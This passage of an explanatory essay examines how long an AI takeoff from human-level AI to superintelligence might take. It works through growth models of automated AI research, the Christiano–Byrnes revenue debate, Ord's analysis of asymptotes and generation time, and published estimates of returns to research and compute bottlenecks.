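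Both estimates also concern how fast the economy grows after the transition, not how long AI takes to get from human level to superintelligence. An economy that doubles every month could have taken a decade to reach that pace. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* separates the questions of whether AI capability will jump, whether an intelligence explosion will occur, and how fast the economy will grow. An explosion may begin only after a period of slower growth beyond human level, so the length of the interval would be uncertain even if we knew that an explosion would occur. If there is no explosion, the new growth rate in the model is still uncertain over several orders of magnitude.

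### Economic impact as evidence

Observations might favour one view over the other even if arguments can't establish a duration. Christiano made such a case in a 2023 discussion with Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher. On the slow view, AI earns tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive, while on the fast view it earns less, though it's hard to say how much less. Christiano supposed that someone who holds the fast view spreads their expectations evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between $10 million and $10 trillion a year, a range of six factors of ten.

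Christiano guessed that large, general AI systems would earn about $1 billion in 2023. At that level, revenue has passed through two of the six factors of ten, which rules out a third of the fast view's possibilities. The slow view expected revenue to get at least this far, so the odds shift in its favour by a factor of 3/2. At $100 billion, two-thirds of the fast view's possibilities are ruled out and the factor is 3. Someone who began with even odds would then give the fast view a 25% chance. Until takeoff happens, evidence of this kind can only count against the fast view, but he thinks that is simply how the two views are related.

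Byrnes objected that he had never made the prediction Christiano ascribed to him. He did not regard language models as early versions of AGI, so his belief in a fast takeoff implied nothing about how much they would earn. He compared it to the law of conservation of energy, which doesn't predict the half-life of tritium but isn't considered less credible for that reason. He also thought it had long been obvious that ordinary AI could earn a billion dollars, since the translation industry alone was worth about $60 billion a year.

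Christiano answered that if such systems transform the world before AGI arrives, the takeoff is slow by definition. Anyone who expects a fast takeoff must therefore expect their impact to stay limited until then. Byrnes asked why their impact couldn't level off at about that of the internet or the car, which would be enormous by ordinary standards but wouldn't change how people should think about AGI. Christiano didn't object to that view, but he asked how likely Byrnes thought each possible level was. Byrnes replied that he would have to think more about it.

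Both have a point. The size of the shift depends on how the fast view's probability is spread across revenue levels, and the even spread was Christiano's own choice. If all of that probability lies between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, revenue of $100 billion is no evidence against the fast view. Christiano accepts this possibility. But the probability has to lie somewhere, and revenue that kept rising past every level it covers would refute the view.

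Revenue is evidence about the order of events, and by that standard even a three-month rise to superintelligence can count as slow. Byrnes called his own view "probably fast takeoff", by which he meant less than two years from when people widely know how AGI works to radically superhuman AI, and he wasn't sure this should be called "fast". To use revenue as evidence about length, someone would have to estimate how likely the observed figures are if the interval lasts three months, two years or twenty years, but Christiano's calculation estimates how likely they are only under the labels "slow" and "fast".

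## How a growth model yields a duration

A growth model attaches a rate of improvement to every level of capability. Once a forecaster has those rates, finding the length of the interval is a matter of addition. Let A stand for the capability of AI systems, on whatever scale the model uses, and suppose that the rate at which A improves depends only on how high it already is:

dA/dt = f(A)

If f(A) is 20 units a year at some level, the next unit takes about a twentieth of a year. More generally, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting milestone, A₀, to the end milestone, A₁, gives the interval:

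T = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to A₁.

This is the integral that Bostrom's ratio led to, with f(A) in place of optimization power divided by recalcitrance. For f, though, economists and AI researchers have proposed specific forms, with parameters that somebody could try to measure. Slow stretches have a large effect on the total time. If AI improves a tenth as fast over the first half of the distance as over the second, the first half takes ten-elevenths of the time.

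### A worked example

The most common form is a power law:

dA/dt = kA^p

The constant k sets the overall pace, and the growth exponent p determines how that pace changes as capability rises. If p is 1, capability grows by the same percentage every year, which is exponential growth. If p is below 1, the percentage falls as capability rises, so each doubling takes longer than the one before. If p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date, which is what explosive growth means in these models.

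Let g be the growth rate at the start, which equals kA₀^(p−1), and let M be the multiple by which capability must rise, A₁/A₀. The integral then has a closed formula:

T = (1 − M^(1−p)) / (g(p − 1))

When p = 1, the formula is T = ln(M)/g.

Suppose that superintelligence requires a thousand times the capability of human-level AI, so M = 1,000. With p = 1.2, M^(1−p) is 1,000^(−0.2), or about 0.25. The numerator is therefore about 0.75, and dividing by 0.2 gives an interval of about 3.74/g. If capability kept its starting growth rate, it would double in ln(2)/g, so the interval is about 5.4 of these initial doubling times.

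| Growth exponent p | Initial doubling times to a thousandfold gain | Initial doubling times to a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 21.5 | 107 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 19.9 |
| 1.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

With p = 1.2, a thousandfold gain takes 5.4 years if the initial doubling time is a year, and 5.4 months if it is a month. With p = 0.8, it takes 21.5 years or 21.5 months. So a process that never becomes explosive can reach a thousandfold gain in under two years, while an explosive one can take more than five. The starting growth rate influences the duration as much as the exponent does, although arguments about whether an intelligence explosion will happen are mostly about the exponent.

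The choice of end milestone matters much more when growth is not explosive. Raising the target from a thousandfold to a millionfold gain adds about 86 initial doubling times if p is 0.8, but only 1.4 if p is 1.2. The choice can also change which process finishes first. An explosive process (p = 1.2) with an initial doubling time of a year reaches a millionfold gain in 6.8 years, while a non-explosive one (p = 0.8) with an initial doubling time of a month takes 8.9 years. For targets below about a 250,000-fold gain, the non-explosive process finishes first.

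With explosive growth, a forecaster needs to define the start milestone more precisely than the end milestone. When p is 1.2, the first tenfold gain takes about half the time needed for a thousandfold gain, so starting the clock after that first gain would roughly halve the interval.

### Where the exponent comes from

Economists usually derive p from a model of research that Charles Jones published in 1995. In Jones's model, technology improves at a rate of

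dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β),

where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for how productive each of them is.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. Researchers who work at the same time may make the same discovery or get in each other's way, so twice as many of them usually achieve less than twice as much. Doubling the workforce doubles the rate of discovery if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5.

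The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. With a constant number of researchers, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−β), so a β of 1 cuts it in half. Jones took β to be positive, so in his model a constant workforce cannot sustain even exponential growth. He attributed the exponential growth of technology to growth in the number of people working on it.

AI could supply that growth by itself. If AI does all of the research, the amount of research labour is the computing power devoted to it, C, multiplied by the efficiency with which AI systems use it. Let A now stand for that efficiency. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Putting L = CA into Jones's equation gives

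dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β).

This is the power law again, with k = δC^λ and

p = 1 + λ − β.

The exponent p exceeds 1 exactly when λ/β exceeds 1. That ratio is the returns to research, r, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) express the same threshold as a requirement that a 1% rise in A raise dA/dt by more than 1%. They note that industries from farming to semiconductors have fallen well short of this with a constant research workforce, and have needed ever more research to keep progress steady.

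The two exponents in the worked example can come from the same λ with different values of β. Suppose λ is 0.8. When efficiency doubles, the AI workforce doubles too, which by itself makes discoveries arrive 1.74 times as fast. If β is 0.6, harder problems divide the growth rate by 1.52, for a net rise of 15%, and p is 1.2. If β is 1, harder problems divide the growth rate by 2, for a net fall of 13%, and p is 0.8.

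The value of r determines whether growth is explosive, but not how explosive it is. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, r is 2 and p is 1.5, and a thousandfold gain takes 2.8 times the initial doubling time. With λ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, r is still 2, but p is only 1.1 and the same gain takes 7.2 times the initial doubling time.

Computing power changes the interval without affecting r or p. If λ is 0.8, ten times as much computing power makes every step 6.3 times as fast. Assigning half of the AI researchers to other work, such as safety, would instead make the interval 1.74 times as long, but it would not stop the growth from being explosive.

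*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses this model to calculate how quickly software progress would accelerate once AI research no longer needs human labour. Its parameter values put p at 1.39, although its λ of 1.40 is above the limit of 1 in Jones's model. At that p, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as the paper assumes, nine doublings would take about 17 months, and AI software would then be improving more than ten times as fast as at the start.

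These 17 months end when progress reaches a certain speed, whatever level AI has reached by then. To use them to estimate how long takeoff lasts, a forecaster would need to show that superintelligence is nine doublings of software quality, a 512-fold gain, beyond human-level AI.

"Doubling in 4.5 months" is also ambiguous. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the reading matters when p is 1.39. If the first doubling actually takes 4.5 months, A reaches infinity after 19.0 months. If 4.5 months is how long A would take to double at its initial percentage growth rate, the first doubling takes only 3.9 months because growth speeds up, and A reaches infinity after 16.7 months. If 4.5 months is how long A would take to double by gaining the same absolute amount every month, A reaches infinity after 11.5 months.

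Li and colleagues also drop the assumption that progress is smooth. In their model, improvements arrive at random, but more often as A rises. If each improvement doubles A and the first takes 4.5 months on average, the average time to infinity is again 19.0 months. But the time is under about 10 months in one case in twenty, and over about 32 months in another one in twenty. This threefold range comes from chance alone, since the calculation treats every parameter as known. The range is narrower if progress consists of many small improvements. They present these numbers as illustrations, not forecasts.

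### Faster than exponential without reaching infinity

No AI system will become infinitely capable, so a model that reaches infinity must stop being accurate before then. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026), a researcher at Oxford University, asks which features of a model cause a vertical asymptote, the date at which its curve becomes infinitely high. He starts from the same integral. If the time needed to climb from A₀ to infinity is finite, the curve has a vertical asymptote. Under the power law, this happens for every p above 1, so all growth faster than exponential seems to reach infinity at a finite date.

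Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the power law. His counterexample is

dA/dt = A log(A).

Here the percentage growth rate is log(A), which rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential curve. But log(A) rises too slowly for A to reach infinity in finite time. The solution is doubly exponential, meaning that log(A) grows exponentially.

Such an equation could describe a real process. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each one becomes slightly more productive as the population grows because they learn from one another's work. If each researcher's contribution is proportional to the logarithm of the population, their total contribution is proportional to A log(A). Ord later found that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had proposed the same equation for the same reason. Ord concedes that the equation falls in a narrow range between exponential growth and growth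 with an asymptote, and that a little duplicated effort could move a process out of that range.

A growth model can yield a short interval even if it has no asymptote. If the population starts at 10,000 AI researchers, the A log(A) equation gives a thousandfold gain in 7.4 initial doubling times and a millionfold gain in 12.2. The thousandfold gain takes 5.4 initial doubling times under the explosive power law with p = 1.2, and 10.0 under exponential growth.

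Ord points out that whether a curve has an asymptote depends on f at every level up to infinity, so measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule one out. If monthly growth rates were 10%, then 20%, then 30%, growth would be faster than exponential, but continuing the pattern would never lead to an asymptote. The length of the interval is easier to estimate in this respect, because it depends only on f between the two milestones.

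Using infinity as the end milestone can also distort an estimate. Li and colleagues consider a forecaster who is sure that p is above 1 but thinks it could be only very slightly above. The forecaster's average wait to reach infinity is then infinite, because the wait is extremely long when p is very close to 1. A finite end milestone avoids this problem, since a thousandfold gain takes less than ten initial doubling times for any p above 1.

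### Generation time

All the equations so far assume that an improvement in AI speeds up research immediately. In practice, developers have to design, train and deploy a new system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of one such round the generation time, a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. As in Fermi's reactor, the speed of the process depends on the generation time as well as on the return.

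To see what difference this makes, let Aₙ be capability after n rounds, and suppose that each round adds an amount that depends on the current level:

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

In the highly explosive case f(A) = A², starting at A = 2, continuous feedback makes capability infinite after half a unit of time. If each round instead takes one unit, capability goes from 2 to 6, then to 42, then to 1,806, and reaches about 3.3 million after four rounds. It remains finite at every date, as it would for any f, because a finite number of rounds that each add a finite amount cannot add up to infinity.

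A vertical asymptote therefore requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the generation time must approach zero quickly enough for the total to stay finite. If the rounds last 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on, infinitely many fit into one year. If they last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, their total grows without limit, so only finitely many fit into any finite period. Capability must also rise past every finite level, but even a constant gain in each round is enough for that.

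Ord illustrates how lopsided these conditions are with two processes. In the first, round n lasts 1/n and multiplies A by 2^A, which is an astronomically large factor after a few rounds, but A does not reach infinity at a finite date. In the second, round n lasts 1/n^1.01, which is barely shorter, and adds only 1/n to A, yet A does reach infinity at a finite date.

An early model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff satisfies both conditions. In it, AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computer chips. They then run on the faster chips, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on, and the speed becomes infinite after four years. This result depends on each new generation of chips arriving in half the time of the last, which factories could not manage for long.

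The time to double capability cannot replace generation time in this analysis. A round that doubles capability in one second has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it in two seconds. If the gains in each round grow quickly enough, the doubling time can fall toward zero even though every round takes three months. Someone who tracked only the doubling time might then expect an asymptote that could never occur. Ord therefore suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

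If the end milestone is finite, the interval is the total length of the rounds needed to reach it. If every round doubles capability, a thousandfold gain takes ten rounds, which last two and a half years at three months each or ten months at one month each. If every round multiplies capability by ten, the same gain takes three rounds, which last nine months at three months each or three months at one month each. Chan and colleagues report that training runs can currently take three months or more, but developers can improve an existing model repeatedly without training a new one from scratch. They think it is unclear how much improvement these methods can produce.

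Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by adding a fixed delay to the continuous version of Jones's model, so that an improvement enlarges the AI workforce only after developers have deployed it. Any such delay removes the asymptote, however large r is. With a delay of three months and r at about 1.39, the logarithm of A eventually doubles every 6.4 months. At that pace, a thousandfold gain would become a millionfold gain in about half a year. The proof assumes that all of the AI's help with research passes through the delay, so it does not cover a system in which some improvements take effect at once.

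### What ends the fast phase

Ord thinks it very unlikely that developers could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. The feedback loops that improve AI run at very different speeds. Replacing the lithography machines that print advanced chips takes decades, improving a model's main training process takes months, and rewriting the software that directs a model's work can take seconds. But the fastest loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. An AI that only rewrote its surrounding software would probably soon run out of useful changes.

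In the scenario he considers most plausible, human researchers first improve AI at a roughly exponential rate. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls toward machine speeds and the growth rate climbs, so progress is faster than exponential. This ends when the generation time cannot fall any further. If each round still multiplies capability by the same factor, growth is then exponential again, but much faster than at the start. Eventually, capability approaches some upper limit and levels off.

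If growth stops accelerating before the end milestone, the interval is longer than if acceleration had continued, and the difference is greater for a more distant milestone. Suppose that p is 1.2 until the growth rate has doubled, which happens after a 32-fold gain, and that the growth rate then stays constant. The time to a thousandfold gain increases only from 5.4 to 6.1 initial doubling times, but the time to a millionfold gain increases from 6.8 to 11.1.

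Progress can be dangerously fast without approaching an asymptote or even accelerating. If AI made research ten times as fast and the growth rate then stopped rising, each year would bring as much progress as a decade at the human pace. Ord thinks this could cause many of the problems people associate with an intelligence explosion.

### Ceilings and changing parameters

The power law has no upper limit. Ord lists several that a real process could meet, including the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network and the information available in training data. Some of these might lie far below the limits of intelligence itself. The simplest way to include a ceiling at a level K is to subtract a term that is negligible at first and cancels all growth at K. For exponential growth, this gives

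dA/dt = kA − kA²/K.

A ceiling has little effect on the interval unless it is close to the end milestone. A thousandfold gain takes 10.0 initial doubling times without a ceiling, 11.0 if the ceiling is at twice the target, and about 20 if it is 0.1% above the target. If the ceiling is below the target, AI never reaches the end milestone. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually drop below 1 because of physical and computational limits, but say it is uncertain how much progress is possible before then.

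The parameters may also change long before AI reaches a ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues explain that p falls if AI labour becomes abundant while something else that research needs, such as human judgement, data or computing power for experiments, stays scarce. Growth might then speed up for a while and slow down again. They do not assume that λ and β are constant, although most applications of Jones's model do.

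The integral still holds when parameters change, since f can have any shape, but a forecaster then has to know f at capability levels no AI has reached. Chan and colleagues point out that economists have checked these models against growth of a few percent a year, so there is little reason to trust them at the rates an intelligence explosion would involve. If growth is accelerating, an early slowdown would also lengthen the takeoff more than a late one, because the early doublings take up most of the time.

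### Efficiency is not intelligence

The derivation from Jones has a more basic gap. It defines A as efficiency, the amount of research AI can do with a given amount of computing power. When A rises a thousandfold, the same computers can run a thousand times as many AI researchers, but each may be no more intelligent than before. Ord therefore says that the model describes an efficiency or labour explosion, and that a real model of an intelligence explosion is still missing.

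This leaves the target multiple, M, without a clear value, because nobody has established how many doublings of efficiency separate human-level AI from superintelligence. Chan and colleagues get around this by assuming that gains in capability increase the effective number of researchers in direct proportion, an assumption they call potentially questionable. They also note that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. If so, gains in intelligence could speed up research more than their model allows.

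Ord regards the efficiency model as a rough lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent whenever that was more useful. But efficiency could improve faster than intelligence. Much recent progress comes from training AI on problems whose answers a computer can check. Where no such check exists, performance might level off even with unlimited computing power. Cunningham and colleagues likewise show that algorithmic efficiency can accelerate without capabilities accelerating, if each further gain in efficiency adds less to what AI can do.

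Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this distinction into Jones's model. Jones measured research labour as a single quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do. The tasks are complements, so extra output on one only partly makes up for a shortage on another.

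Neither kind of progress is enough alone. If efficiency rises but humans must still do a tenth of the tasks, those tasks eventually limit output. In the strictest case, where research needs every task in fixed proportions, unlimited AI labour could raise output at most tenfold, by freeing all the human researchers to work on the remaining tenth. With Tadepalli's baseline degree of substitution, the limit is about 370-fold. If capability rises but efficiency does not, developers spread the same AI labour over more tasks, and total output cannot exceed what the existing humans and computers could do together.

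Growth keeps accelerating in this model only if two conditions hold:

λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β

Here, when the level of technology rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the human-only share of tasks shrinks by μ%, while σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. Exceeding one condition does not make up for failing the other. In simulations with uncertain inputs, both conditions held in 49% of cases, and the efficiency condition was usually harder to meet. Tadepalli cautions that the 49% figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion.

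The conditions concern whether growth accelerates indefinitely, so they do not yield a duration. The model also does not fully cover superintelligence, because its measure of capability counts only tasks that humans can already do. An AI that was much better than any human at choosing research directions would count as doing an existing task more efficiently. Tadepalli acknowledges that this leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement, which is prominent in some other forecasts.

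## What has to be measured, and the estimates so far

A growth model gives a duration in months only after someone sets its parameters. Apart from the starting growth rate, the main unknowns are the returns to research, how far AI labour can replace computing power for experiments, how long it takes to retrain models, and how much room for improvement is left. Researchers have published estimates of the first two, but they have little more than indirect evidence about the last two.

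To compare how much each unknown affects the interval, most of the calculations below estimate how long a thousandfold gain in software efficiency would take, measured in initial doubling times. Unless stated otherwise, λ (the exponent for duplicated effort) is 0.8, as in the earlier example. The results are not forecasts, because superintelligence may need a larger or smaller gain.

### Returns to research

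Researchers usually calculate the returns to research, r, from a period in which software efficiency and research input both grew at steady rates:

r = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research input

In Jones's model, progress is steady when the extra research exactly makes up for ideas getting harder to find. The value of r is 1 if efficiency and research input both triple every year, and about 1.6 if efficiency triples while research input only doubles.

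Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used this ratio in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought. According to Tadepalli, they compared how quickly software efficiency had doubled in several fields with how quickly research input had grown. For AI, they measured how much less computing power it took to reach a given performance in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. Their estimates of r ranged from 1 to 4.

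Ho and Whitfill (2025) made new estimates for the research organisation Epoch AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They measured research input by the number of papers published in a field, which allows for differences in researchers' productivity. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, drew on computer vision. An earlier study by Ege Erdil and colleagues used computer chess. Chess offers an unusually good record of software improvement for a single program, but that record may be weak evidence about language models.

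| Estimate | Field | Central r | Range of r | Initial doubling times to a thousandfold gain, across the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several | None given | 1–4 | 10 to 2.4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 4,800 to 2.5 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 270 to 7.5 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 8.4 to 2.6 |
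| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 33 to 3.3 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 1,300 to 2.9 |

The ranges are not all the same kind of statistical interval, but most of them include 1. The takeoff time varies only modestly with values above 1 but rises steeply as the value falls below it. If the initial doubling time is one year, Tadepalli's range gives times from under three years to well over a thousand. The longest times hold only if the stock of hardware never grows, so they mean that software alone would not bring about a takeoff, rather than that AI would take a millennium to improve.

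Even the central values are sensitive to what counts as research input. Ho and Whitfill also tried combining staff and computing power at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Each year, staff grew about 2.3-fold and computing power about 3.7-fold, while the efficiency of language models tripled. They gave computing power two-thirds of the weight, roughly their guess at its share of research spending. These figures give an r of about 0.96. Counting only staff would give about 1.3.

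Neither measure captures everything that contributes to progress. A count of papers on language misses relevant research from other fields. For example, language models rely on "residual connections", which let signals skip layers of a network and owe much to work in computer vision. Data from AI companies leave out universities, where research input has probably grown more slowly, so including them would raise r. For output, Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress and had to assume that it was constant, although progress may have accelerated with models trained to reason step by step.

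Tadepalli measures efficiency in running models rather than training them, because once AI does research, the number of AI researchers depends on how much computing power it takes to run a model. His most direct evidence is the falling price of getting a fixed score from freely available models on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, this implies that efficiency rose about 3.2-fold a year. Because the estimate rests on few models over a short period, he combines it with three others based on training. One of these is a gain of only about 9% a year. The value of r would be about 0.1 if the 9% figure were right, and about 1.4 if the 3.2-fold figure were.

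This disagreement is the main reason Tadepalli cannot tell whether an explosion would occur. In his simulations, learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty, while learning all his other inputs together would remove 24%. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress, and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

Tadepalli also estimates returns for capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do. He uses the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. An AI's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the AI completes in 50% of attempts. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests, he estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. He attributes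 a little under half of the growth in time horizons to better software. The returns come to 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22, so capability seems much less likely than efficiency to stop an explosion. But he assumes that an AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none longer, and that METR's tasks resemble AI research.

AI companies could improve all of these estimates by publishing data they already hold. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the computing power used to train models since 2024, staff numbers that separate researchers from other employees, and spending on experiments and on running AI systems as researchers. They found no public data on spending to run AI researchers, even though OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

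### Replacing experiments with AI labour

AI systems that do research need computing power to test their ideas, and a company may be able to copy them faster than it can buy more chips. How much this slows research depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When computing power becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers, a company that minimises its costs increases its ratio of computing power to researchers by σ%. If σ is 0, research needs the two in fixed proportions, while if σ is above 1, more of one can make up for almost any shortage of the other.

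Economists usually describe this with the formula

F = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

Here F is total research input, L is labour and K is computing power for experiments, each measured relative to its present level. The weights of one-half are only an example. The table shows how much research would speed up if labour grew while computing power stayed fixed, assuming no effort is duplicated.

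| Elasticity of substitution, σ | Speed-up from a thousand times as much labour | Speed-up from unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| 0.83 | 10-fold | 32-fold |
| 1 | 32-fold | No limit |
| 2 | 270-fold | No limit |

A thousandfold increase in labour is a realistic case. Chan and colleagues calculate that one leading developer's present computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level AI needed about as much computing power as today's systems. Such companies now employ thousands. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* likewise finds that, with a σ of 0.83, even unlimited superintelligent labour would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. A year of progress would still take less than two weeks at that speed, so the interval may be short even if a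 bottleneck eventually stops the acceleration.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how the companies' use of labour and computing power changed with relative prices. If companies shift heavily towards whichever input becomes cheaper, the two are probably good substitutes.

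Whitfill and Wu's answer depended on how they specified the model. Tadepalli summarises their estimates as ranging from substitutes to inputs needed in fixed proportions. Which estimate is right depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If a useful experiment always takes 1% as much computing power as a full training run, a company that has ten times as many chips and makes its training runs ten times as large can run no more experiments than before. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, a software intelligence explosion is not possible if experiments have to grow in this way.

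Nobody knows how much small experiments can tell researchers about what works in a much larger model. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and AI systems might find better ways to do so. Extra labour could also go into designing experiments more carefully and choosing which to run.

More efficient software could also ease the bottleneck. If it halves the computing power each experiment needs, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. Labour and experiments would then grow together on fixed hardware. But if each experiment must use a constant share of the chips used for a full training run, greater efficiency does not increase the number of experiments.

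Ho and Whitfill assume that σ is 1 and that computing power accounts for two-thirds of research input. Under these assumptions, doubling AI labour while computing power stays fixed raises research input by only about 26%, and every estimate of r falls to a third of its value. The central estimate drops from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models and from 1.26 to 0.42 for computer vision. Only the top of the range for language models stays above 1, at 1.07.

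With r starting at 1.89, a thousandfold gain takes 3.5 initial doubling times if experiments don't limit research, 18 under Ho and Whitfill's assumption, and 60 if research needs labour and experiments in fixed proportions. The initial doubling time is also shorter when labour can more easily substitute for experiments, because a new AI workforce then speeds up research more.

### The cost of retraining

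Some improvements require a new training run, which takes time and uses chips that could otherwise run experiments. The chips seem to be the smaller problem. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

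Time is harder to save. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much slow processes such as training runs would hold back progress. Developers could repeatedly improve the same model, and they could also use efficiency gains to shorten each run.

Shortening training runs saves time but requires more software progress. Suppose that software efficiency quadruples between runs and that the research itself takes no time. If every run lasts three months, the effective amount of training quadruples with each run and reaches roughly a thousand times its original level after five runs, which take fifteen months. If developers instead use half of each gain (on a logarithmic scale) to shorten the run, effective training only doubles each time, so they need ten runs. These last six weeks, then three weeks and so on, so all ten fit into about three months. But researchers would have to improve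 efficiency about a millionfold instead of a thousandfold. Shorter runs therefore help only if software progress is very fast and has a lot of room to continue.

To measure how much progress requires a full training run, a developer could have one team improve a fixed model while another trains a new model with the same methods, then compare the models' capabilities. Developers could also publish how long their runs last and how much each new generation gains from training from scratch. Without such data, three months per generation is a reasonable figure for a full run today, but not the minimum time AI needs to improve.

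### The distance to a ceiling

Software can improve only so far on a given stock of hardware. The limit is easy to see for some parts of an AI system. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel, the low-level code that carries out calculations on a chip. If a kernel already uses 50% of the chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed. Other algorithms, however, have improved by orders of magnitude and may continue to do so.

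The parts of training that AI cannot improve can also limit overall progress. Suppose training requires two processes, each taking half of the computing power. If AI makes one a thousand times more efficient but cannot improve the other, training becomes only about twice as efficient overall. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making models run faster, and less in designing new kinds of model. The result could be a "growth spurt", in which progress accelerates until the parts AI can improve use little of the computing power.

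The training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on a standard measure of prediction error had fallen by a factor of about 700 by 2026. A thousandfold gain is only slightly larger than the gain researchers made in those seven years. But they were also rapidly increasing the size of their training runs, which matters for the comparison.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues examined this by retraining older kinds of language model with and without particular innovations, then extrapolating the results to the largest training runs. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. According to Tadepalli, a factor of 2,700 came from innovations whose benefit depends on scale, and the remaining factor of only about 2.6 was the same at every scale. If future innovations are similar, developers may run out of useful software improvements unless they also add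 computing power for training.

Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of this limit, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and training compute. Once efficiency has caught up with training compute, better algorithms don't raise capability until developers add chips. But the pattern in the data could have another cause. Companies that were rapidly adding chips had good reason to look for innovations that worked at large scale. With a fixed stock of chips, they might look for other kinds of innovations and find more than the historical record suggests.

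The overall ceiling can't be inferred from these results, because Tadepalli's model has no upper limit on efficiency, and Cunningham and colleagues discuss limits only for particular algorithms. A forecaster could start by listing the main parts of an AI system, recording how close each is to a known limit, and tracking which ones AI research is improving. It is straightforward to compare kernels with a known limit, but nobody knows the best possible way to learn from a given amount of data.

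As the earlier calculations showed, a ceiling has little effect on the length of the interval unless it is near or below the end milestone. If the ceiling is below superintelligence, that length depends on how quickly companies can build more hardware.

### How strong is the loop?

Instead of estimating every bottleneck separately, Cunningham and colleagues combine them into a single test. In their baseline model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. They call progress a self-sustaining acceleration if AI's growth rate keeps rising without any growth in the human workforce or in computing power. This happens when the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

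- the returns to research
- the percentage rise in research effort for each 1% rise in AI capability
- the percentage rise in capability for each 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score. Historical data suggest that each additional ECI point requires about 15% more efficiency. Efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so they set the returns to research at 1, which means that 15% more efficiency requires about 15% more research effort. If an AI that scores one point higher raises research effort by at least 15%, that increase is enough to gain the next point, and the loop sustains itself.

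The evidence Cunningham and colleagues use implies that the actual figure is about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Over roughly the same period, Anthropic's engineers went from little or no measurable benefit from AI to reporting that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated the benefit, so the true figure should be lower still. They conclude that feedback was not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, although it appeared to be getting stronger.

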